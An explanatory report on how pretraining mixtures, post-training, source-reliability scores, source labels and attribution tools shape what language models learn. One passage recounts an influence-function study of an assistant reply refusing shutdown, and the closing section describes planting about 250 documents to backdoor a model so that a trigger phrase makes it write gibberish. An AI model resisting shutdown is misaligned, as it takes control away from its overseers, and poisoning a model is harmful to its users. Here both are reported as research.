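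For skills, saving the best text for the end doesn't always work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) added specialised text to the mixture at different points, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into training, and at weights from 10% to 80%. With code, a high weight helped if it began early but did harm if it began late, so a developer who adds a source late can't simply compensate by giving it more weight. In the maths experiments in *Beyond Data Schedule*, text placed last was far more effective than text placed first, but those experiments compared more extreme schedules, in which the maths text was absent for much of training.

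### What post-training changes

Post-training can change which of the things a model has learned appear in its answers. Training on example answers still teaches the model to predict the next token, but the text is now what the developer wants an assistant to write. Training on preferences and rewards makes the model more likely to give replies that people, programs or other models rate highly.

In the earlier example, 90 web pages state A and 10 state B, and a pretrained model gives B a probability of 0.1. If the developer thinks B is right, it can reward B. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as concentrating probability on high-reward answers, typically with a limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. If that limit takes the form of a standard penalty of strength β, the best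 solution is

> new odds of B = old odds of B × e^((reward for B − reward for A) / β)

The odds of B are its probability divided by that of A. Suppose B earns a reward of 1, A earns nothing and β is 0.25. The odds of B rise about 55-fold, and its probability goes from 0.1 to 0.86. If only one page in 1,000 had stated B, the same reward would raise its probability from 0.001 to just 0.05. The pretraining mixture still matters, because the reward multiplies the odds that the mixture set. In practice the rarer answer might gain even less, since the model would seldom write it and the developer would have few chances to reward it.

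In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with answer formats. They trained small models from scratch on mathematical text, including collections of solved problems in distinct formats. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The models quickly settled on a single format from the pretraining mixture.

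The number of times a collection was repeated in pretraining could decide which solution style a model used after reinforcement learning. One 150-million-parameter model's pretraining included four passes through a collection called OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its solutions in that collection's style and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM. Afterwards it used almost only the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. A second model, pretrained with eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar split, and TinyGSM was again more accurate. But it ended up using almost only the OpenMathInstruct1 style and solved fewer problems. The extra repetition had little visible effect on the model's answers until reinforcement learning amplified it. Model size also affected which style a model ended up using. On one mixture where the small model ended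 up writing code, a 1-billion-parameter model ended up writing mostly in ordinary language.

Developers also influence the result through the problems they choose. In the artificial tasks of *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned through reinforcement learning to use the reasoning pattern that suited each kind of problem. When the developer used more problems of one kind, the pattern suited to it became more common in the answers.

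### How much of the mixture's effect survives

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best pretraining mixtures are still the best after fine-tuning on example answers. They trained models on nine mixtures, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and compared their scores on 20 benchmarks before and after. The average correlation was 0.59 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 for models with 240 million, where 1 would mean the scores kept exactly the same pattern. At 0.59, the earlier scores account for roughly a third of the later differences between mixtures.

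The link was stronger for science and everyday reasoning than for tests of fine distinctions in meaning. On two language tests, the correlation was negative for the smaller models, so mixtures that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to score lower than the others afterwards. Each of these correlations is uncertain because it is based on only nine mixtures. They also describe test scores, and a particular claim from the web might survive fine-tuning better or worse than a skill does.

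Some effects of the pretraining mixture appear only after post-training, so a weak correlation right after pretraining doesn't prove that the mixture has little effect. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) trained models on 1 trillion tokens each, some with 20% reasoning data and some with none, then followed them through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Theoretical Perspectives*, good pretraining data can give a model abilities that stay hidden until post-training. The same work found that a large fine-tuning set can erase the benefits of good pretraining data.

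Some evidence suggests that what a model learns early in training is harder to undo. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two safety studies in which post-training had more trouble removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that the effects of stories about well-behaved AI persisted through standard post-training.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a delayed effect of the same kind. Its experiments mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining. Models with and without this early exposure could look the same after post-training, but after further fine-tuning on another task, the models with early exposure kept more of the skill learned in post-training. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, some features are active only in the post-training task. Later training on other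 tasks produces no gradient for those features, so whatever the language model has stored in them stays intact. A developer who compared the two models straight after post-training could therefore miss a benefit of early exposure that appears only when a customer fine-tunes them.

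## Are sources scored for trustworthiness, and do models learn whom to trust?

A developer who wanted a model to favour accurate websites could estimate how often each site gets its facts right and give the accurate ones larger sampling weights. The scores in published pipelines mostly measure other things. Olmo 3's classifier scores pages by their resemblance to chosen text, FineWeb-Edu's scores them by educational value, and WebText selected pages by their popularity on Reddit. These are poor substitutes for accuracy. When Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, its scores did not correspond to factual reliability.

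A few steps come closer to scoring trustworthiness. LLaMA's classifier learned from pages that Wikipedia cites, and Wikipedia asks its editors to cite reliable sources. But the classifier learned what such pages look like, so an inaccurate page that resembles them could pass. The Olmo team also chose some websites by hand because it considered them valuable. That choice may reflect someone's opinion of the sites' accuracy, but it doesn't measure how accurate they are.

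The Chinese company StepFun describes its data pipeline in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Its crawler, which processes about a billion pages a day, uses a classifier to skip pages written for search engines and to keep shops and online tools from crowding out other sites. Six small scorers then sort the web pages into five quality tiers, and the company trains on the top three. None of the steps StepFun names checks a website's facts, but it doesn't disclose what the six scorers measure, so one of them could.

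The uncertainty is greater for closed commercial models. OpenAI's overview mentions removing known spam sites and personal-data aggregators but gives no detailed criteria. A company could buy reliability ratings from a firm such as NewsGuard, or make its own, without disclosing it. These accounts contain no evidence that developers score websites for factual reliability, but they don't rule it out.

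### How to compute a reliability score

Reliability scores for websites do exist, mainly for research and for tools that warn readers. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, the authors publish a dataset of 2,672 domains, meant for browser extensions, with the formula behind each score:

> score = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy.news score + 0.15 × fact-checks + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age

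The category comes from two existing lists of problem websites, OpenSources and Iffy.news. It is worth 0 for "fake", 0.1 for "conspiracy", 0.2 for "unreliable", 0.3 for "satire", 0.5 for "mixed" and 1 for "reliable". The Iffy.news score is that project's own rating from 0 to 1. The other three values come from public records:

> fact-checks = 1 − log₁₀(reviewed claims + 1) / 1.7, but never below 0
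>
> popularity = 1 − log₁₀(popularity rank) / 6
>
> age = years since registration / 20, but never above 1

(The published fact-check formula lacks the "+ 1", but the dataset's stated value of 0.82 for one claim requires it.)

Here is the calculation for an invented site with a mixed record:

| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category: mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Iffy.news score | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
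| Nine claims reviewed by fact-checkers | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 10,000th most popular site | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Registered ten years ago | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.414 |

The weights add up to 0.90, but the highest score in the dataset is 0.962. The missing 0.10 probably goes to the category, which would raise this site's score to 0.464.

When a signal is missing, its weight also goes to the category. Oddly, this means a single fact-check improves a "fake" site's score. The site gets nothing for fact-checks if nobody has reviewed its claims, but gets 0.15 × 0.82, or about 0.12, if fact-checkers have reviewed one.

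Fact-checkers had reviewed claims from only 67 of the 2,672 domains, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often most of them are wrong. The scores mainly summarise the judgements of the people who compiled the two lists. Loth and colleagues note that a domain's age adds little, because many misinformation sites are long established. Half of all the domains in the dataset are at least 14 years old.

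The dataset also covers very little of the web, with about one domain for every 12,400 in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Only eight of its domains count as reliable, and a site's absence means its reliability is unknown. A developer could use CRED-1 as a blocklist, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to prefer the cyclist's site to a content farm that neither list mentions.

### Objections to rating whole websites

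A single score for a website ignores what each claim is about. A local newspaper may be dependable on council meetings but poor on medicine. Guan (2026) notes in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* that how a source's credibility should depend on the claim is still an open problem.

Ranking sources by type has the same weakness. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The three researchers think trust in institutions is generally good, but argue that no ranking is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and people it has mistreated may know more about the matter than its official account includes.

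Ratings also go out of date. CRED-1 describes websites as they stood in February 2026, while a training corpus may include pages saved many years earlier. If a respected newspaper's old domain now hosts invented stories, its current rating would count against the newspaper's old articles. Most of the rated sites publish in English, so a developer who relied on the dataset would screen English misinformation more thoroughly than misinformation in other languages.

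A rough rating could still be useful. Under Mohri and colleagues' formula for filtering false text, a filter makes correct answers more likely whenever it removes a larger share of the incorrect text than of the correct text. Blocking sites that invent news would probably meet that condition. The case for blocking "mixed" sites, which make up half of CRED-1, is weaker because they also publish accurate reports.

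### Learning reliability from agreement

A model might come to favour accurate sources without any ratings, because a source that agrees with the rest of the corpus helps to predict it. Suppose one site's statements match other pages 90% of the time and another's match them half the time. The sites disagree about a fact with two possible answers. The better site gives B, the other gives A, and the model then has to predict what a third page will state. If both answers were equally likely to begin with and the sites make their mistakes independently,

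> odds of B = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 9

so the best prediction for B is 0.9, and a model that has learned the two sites' records will have a lower loss than one that treats them as equals.

This only works if the model can tell sites apart, by name, layout or writing style, and if other pages cover the same facts. It also rewards agreement rather than truth. When most pages repeat a myth, a site that corrects it is a poor guide to what other pages contain. Content farms that paraphrase each other would look reliable.

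A model can learn to predict a source's text without learning to rely on what it says. For example, it can learn that fan fiction often mentions dragons without becoming more likely to answer that dragons exist. To detect reliance, researchers have to teach a model new statements from different sources, then ask it about their content without naming a source.

### Two early tests

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this with a pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first circulated in 2023. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with made-up aliases. They then wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source.

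In the first of two training stages, the model trained on definitions of aliases together with questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, a third with the reliable tag, a third with the unreliable tag, and a third with a new tag for comparison. The team then asked the model questions about those new aliases.

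The model answered better when a definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repeats. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, and the model predicted both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so the difference must have come from how reliable each tag had been earlier. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

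A source's good record could also outweigh evidence against a particular claim. In a variant where 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. A model might likewise absorb an otherwise accurate website's mistakes more than a less reliable site's correct claims.

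The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it doesn't depend on knowledge from pretraining. Other results are harder to interpret. When the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. The effect also disappeared when the person's name didn't come last in the definition, and web pages state facts in different orders.

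Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation. They found that the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with the gradients for the matching questions, so learning such a definition also helped with the answers. They don't know what causes this alignment. They call their datasets toy datasets and leave tests on real training text to future work.

The second experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included a description with no source, which matched one outlet's description. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews's, then asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots.

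| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave the TechNews answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned which outlet to follow from each outlet's record on other chatbots. The 92% in the third row is a score, not the model's confidence, because a model that always picks the most probable answer would score 100% even if its confidence were a steady 75%.

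This experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive. Both papers used fine-tuning on small artificial datasets in which each statement had a clear marker. But pretraining covers trillions of tokens of varied text, and pages often lack a clear sign of their origin.

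### Adding source labels

Developers usually discard a page's web address when they prepare the text, so the model doesn't see which site the page came from unless the text mentions it. A source label restores that information, typically as a line before the page. In most experiments the label has zero weight in the loss, so the model can use it to predict the page but doesn't learn to write labels.

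In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li suggested labelling text with domain names, after an experiment that mixed synthetic biographies with unrelated text. According to the summary in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), putting a special token in front of each biography helped the model memorise more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the model recognise a high-quality source, and that web addresses could do the same. But the biographies were useful because they contained the tested facts and the other text didn't, so the experiment didn't compare true statements with false ones.

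Gao and colleagues tried the idea on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name before each page for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with a third less text.

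When the team replaced each domain name with its own random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the names themselves didn't matter. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping related pages. They suggest that the model may learn which groups deserve more attention, or it may organise the text better without learning anything about each group's quality. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model could learn about a group's quality as easily from a random string as from a name.

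### Which labels help?

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) reached a narrower conclusion, that only web addresses sped up training. It tested 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Quality scores and topic labels made no clear difference, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. With five worked examples in the test prompt, the address raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, the average rose only from 46.7% to 46.9%.

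They couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because the data, models or testing software differed. Their method mixed labelled and unlabelled pages throughout training and used the full address instead of the domain.

Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, showed that quality scores and topics can help if they are detailed enough:

| Text placed before each page | Average score on nine tests |
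|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Quality score, rounded to three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens, the same on every page | 47.1% |

This explains part of the disagreement. MeCo's topic labels were free descriptions and worked, while the fixed categories in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* didn't. The coarse quality score also gave the model little information, because FineWeb-Edu had already removed every page that scored below 3 out of 5. The gap between 47.7% and 47.3% is small, so the ranking of the successful labels is less certain than the difference between fine and coarse ones.

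The last row gives a reason not to treat these gains as a measure of learned trust. The same five tokens appeared on every page, so they carried no information about its source, yet they produced about 40% of the improvement that full addresses did. The model learned to use them differently for pages of different quality, which it must have inferred from the text itself.

Labeling pages with both their address and the detailed quality score sped up early training, but the advantage over using no label didn't last. The two labels may give the model some of the same information, since models trained with addresses also represented a page's quality more clearly in their internal activity.

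StepFun used labels at production scale in Step 3.5 Flash, a 196-billion-parameter model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. A readable line before each document gives its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict this line. StepFun then set the line's weight in the loss to zero but kept the line as context, because it expected the model to have learned to use the labels by then. Its description of the labels doesn't compare the model with one trained without them.

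### Faster learning and greater accuracy

These experiments mostly measure how much text a model needs to reach a given average score, not whether it learns to prefer true statements to false ones. MeCo raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary training on 240 billion tokens raised it to 37.8%, so most of the gain may reflect faster learning.

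A lower training loss is no better as evidence. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that web addresses made the loss fall faster partly because a model can copy words from the address. If the address of the cyclist's page ends in "regrease-three-speed-hub", the model can more easily predict "regrease", "three-speed" and "hub" without learning anything about whether the advice is sound.

Labels also let users steer a model. When Gao and colleagues put the domain of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before questions that test common sense, their model scored 60.9%. It scored 53.6% with the domain of the forum 4chan and 54.7% with no label. The model had evidently learned that the text on these sites differs. An invented domain, factquizmaster.com, also worked in their tests, so a label can improve answers without naming a real source.

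### How finished models treat named sources

Another group of tests puts conflicting statements in the prompt and names their sources. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added a source to each table:

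> preference for a source = probability of its answer with sources named − probability with no sources named

If the model gave an answer a 50% probability without sources and 65% with them, the preference would be 15 percentage points. The team switched the order of the tables to cancel any tendency of the model to pick the first one.

In the models' combined preferences, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

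Repetition could reverse the ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favoured the user's answer. The second copy shifted the result by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no new source. When the researchers listed two users above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer.

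Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. The questions were multiple-choice and left no room for step-by-step reasoning, so an assistant that compares its sources before answering might do better.

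In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) looked at more practical tasks. They generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. When a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures for, say, an agency's budget, the best models usually chose the reliable one. But when the only relevant document was unreliable, every model repeated its figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always, despite instructions to ignore such sources and answer "I don't know".

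The same models could correctly say which sources were better when asked directly, so many of the errors came from failing to act on that judgement. Models that reason before answering did better on all the tasks, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may well have improved.

Learn2Discern, a 2026 test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, uses real news outlets with outside reliability ratings. As Guan explains, it distinguishes misjudging a source from judging it correctly but ignoring that judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), apparently the paper on this test, reports a correlation of only 0.089 between the outside ratings and how far models shifted towards the outlets' claims. When models first rated each outlet themselves, their shifts had a 0.46 correlation with their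 own ratings.

Misjudged sources therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, but 0.46 is still well below what consistent use of the ratings would give. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking the outlet's reliability into account. The test may understate their ability, because a user told the model what an outlet had supposedly reported, so its answer could reflect reasonable doubt about the user instead of the outlet.

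Even an exact statement of reliability may have the wrong effect. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with advice from a predictor and a statement of how often the predictor is right. If that rate is r and the predictor otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its advice should change the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of

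> 3r / (1 − r)

At 25% the factor is 1, so the advice is worthless. At 0% the factor is 0, so the model should rule out the suggested answer. Both models moved towards that answer in each case, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%.

Models can make better use of a record they can inspect. Guan gave six models a log of weekly river forecasts by two villagers, who each made 20. One was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new river predictions more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five also gave that villager more credence on the natural causes of other local events, but hardly any more on spiritual causes.

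### Why a prompt can't reveal how training treated sources

These preferences don't show that training gave more weight to official websites. The agencies, newspapers and users in *Whose Facts Win?* were fictional, so no training page came from any of them. The models must have applied something they had learned about kinds of source. They could have learned this from journalism textbooks, arguments about fake news or Wikipedia's rules on citations, all of which discuss whom people trust. A model can learn from such text to prefer a government register to an anonymous account even if every page had the same influence in training.

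Schuster and colleagues argue that the preferences reflect human judgements in the training data, but they didn't test where the preferences came from. All 13 models had also been through post-training, which can reward an assistant for deferring to official sources, so the preferences could come from that stage or from pretraining.

A model that fails to judge the reliability of text in its prompt may still have learned something about reliability in pretraining. It might have absorbed more from accurate websites and still copy a figure from fan fiction when that is the only figure in the prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt instead of training on them, the model used them to answer but did not show the difference between the tags that it had learned in training.

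A direct test would pretrain two models on almost the same pages. In one corpus, site X would usually agree with the other pages and site Y would often contradict them. In the other corpus, their roles would be reversed. Both models would then train on the same new claims from X and Y and answer questions that name neither site. If each model favoured claims from the site with the better record in its own corpus, pretraining would have taught it which site to trust. Until someone runs such a test at a realistic scale, it is uncertain whether a long record of accurate repair guides gives the cyclist's next page any extra influence.

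## How can anyone tell which pages shaped a model?

The experiment proposed above would train two models on almost the same pages and compare them. That comparison also gives "shaped" a precise meaning. A page shaped a model if the model would have turned out differently without it. Matlin and colleagues write this counterfactual as a difference between two finished models:

> effect of removing a page = f(model trained without the page) − f(model trained with it)

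Here f is whatever someone wants to explain, such as the probability that the model recommends marine grease for a three-speed hub. Two runs on identical pages differ if they start from different random parameters, so a fair comparison has to average over many runs or hold everything else fixed. Removing a page, showing it slightly more often, and replacing the whole mixture are different changes, and Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others.

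Measuring a single page's effect on a model takes at least one extra pretraining run, so doing this for every page in a corpus of billions is infeasible. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effects of a few short passages using small models. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, in groups of four. The models in each group started identical and were trained on the same text in the same order, except for one of the 256 sequences in a single early batch. For three of the four models, that sequence contained a 194-token passage, a different one for each model.

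Fifty steps later, models that had read one of the two passages of ordinary prose gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had read the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage. The effect had clearly shrunk for one passage, but the test for the other was too weak to rule out an effect as large as the original. The passages appeared only once, very early in training, so a page that is repeated or shown late could well have a larger lasting effect.

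Inserting a passage changed a model's final parameters 44% as much as using a different random start did, yet the models with and without the passage predicted new text almost equally well. How far a page moves the parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes what the model does.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a page without retraining. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a corpus of N equally weighted pages, the formula is

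> estimated change in f = (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

∇ℓ is the gradient of the page's loss, and ∇f is the gradient of f. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the estimate in directions where moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. A page gets a large score if it moves the parameters in a direction that affects f and raises the loss on other pages only slowly.

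A model with a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of A, can represent the dispute with 90 pages for A and 10 for B. Here f is p, the probability of A. Training brings p to 0.9, where ∇f and H both equal p(1 − p), or 0.09, and cancel. The loss gradient is p − 1 = −0.1 for an A page and p = 0.9 for a B page. Dividing each gradient by 100, the number of pages, gives the estimated change in p from removing that page, which is −0.001 for an A page and +0.009 for a B page.

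| Pages removed | Estimated p | p after actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One A page | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| One B page | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 80 A pages (adding up 80 estimates) | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The estimates for single pages are almost exact, but their sum for 80 pages is badly wrong because each estimate assumes the other pages stay in the training data. The A pages together decide the answer, even though each has a tiny score. Matlin and colleagues make the same point about real corpora, where individual documents' scores don't add up to the group's effect.

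For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, but developers normally stop before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match the original counterfactual poorly. The functions more closely approximate the effect of giving the page slightly more weight while keeping the finished model near its current state. A page that taught the model something early in training may score close to zero if thousands of later pages reinforced it.

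Grosse and colleagues used the scores to look for training text that influenced a reply in which an assistant said it did not want its operators to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many sequences. A training sequence had almost no influence if it put the phrases related to the answer before those related to the question. The team could search only part of the pretraining corpus, so it probably missed some text that was more influential than what it found.

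Later evaluations have reached different conclusions about how far to trust such scores. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour, as with the twin models in *Learned, Then Lost*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, retrained a small model to confirm that it no longer handled the pattern, and checked whether influence scores for the original model pointed to the removed sentences.

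For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30% in the largest model, while a simple word search found the pattern every time. Many of the other top-scoring sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents software that computes the scores on average 3.2 times as fast as the quickest earlier libraries.

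### Why a page that states a fact may score low

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the pages that most influence a factual answer are the ones that state the fact. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training corpus. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked the passages by influence, using TrackStar, and by two ordinary search methods. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages from each ranking in turn and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

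| Ranking method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar chose had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. These tests add a passage at the end of training, so they don't measure what would have happened if the model had never seen it.

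Part of the explanation is that the model may have already learned the fact. The factor 1 − p then makes its gradient on a statement of that fact small, even if the model first learned the fact from that statement much earlier. Models also answer partly from general associations. When the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The passage doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it could strengthen the link between the name and Ethiopia. When the model had to give another man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

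Some top passages are errors. TrackStar ranked an advertisement for a comedy podcast first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. However, Chang and colleagues found that high-scoring passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between the passages that score highest and those that state the fact may be smaller in today's largest models.

Work by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that in small models, the sentences that most influence an answer often don't state the fact itself. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact named both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. If the cyclist's page is the only one that explains how to regrease a particular hub, the model's answer may still depend more on thousands of pages about bearings in general.

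### Matching an answer to the training text

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the words in the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

The tool uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up part of an answer, the tool finds where that text would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be next to that place, so the tool doesn't have to scan the corpus. It collects the longest word-for-word matches, multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each, and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. For a typical answer of 458 tokens,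 it keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by the words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

A user can then open a matching page, read the claim in context and judge the quality of the source. A match doesn't show that the page caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. A model could have learned a common phrase from any of hundreds of pages, or put it together from parts. A model can also learn something from a page and later express it in different words, which leaves no match to find.

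Even light rewording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that also appeared in many other documents. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source.

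Exact matching also requires the complete training text, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless they get access to that text from the developer or through a lawsuit.

### Training with and without a source

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by leaving out a whole source, training a small model on the rest and comparing it with a model trained on everything. This measures the source's actual effect, and it takes one pair of runs per source instead of one per page. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they removed text about risky biology from their pretraining data.

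The result can still be hard to interpret, because other pages may supply the same information. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact the model had learned, along with many that named only one, and trained a new model. It got 261 of those facts wrong but still got about 400 right. The search probably missed some sentences, and some answers are easy to infer from related text. The new model also got some other facts right that the first had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Removing mentions of Warsaw, for instance, could make the model less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of another country.

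A source can therefore look unimportant because another source covers the same ground. Removing one of two encyclopedias might change little, but removing both would change a lot. The result may also depend on the model's size, on what text replaces the missing source, and on chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random start for each amount of text.

Retraining is also the best check on influence scores. Matlin and colleagues describe a study in which Coalson and colleagues used these scores to look for the causes of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents had received high scores along with toxic passages. When the researchers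 instead suppressed small clusters of high-scoring tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

### A few pages with a large effect

A source's share of the training text is not a reliable substitute for these imperfect tools, because even a tiny share can sometimes influence a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

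The number of planted documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred planted documents weren't enough for any of the models.

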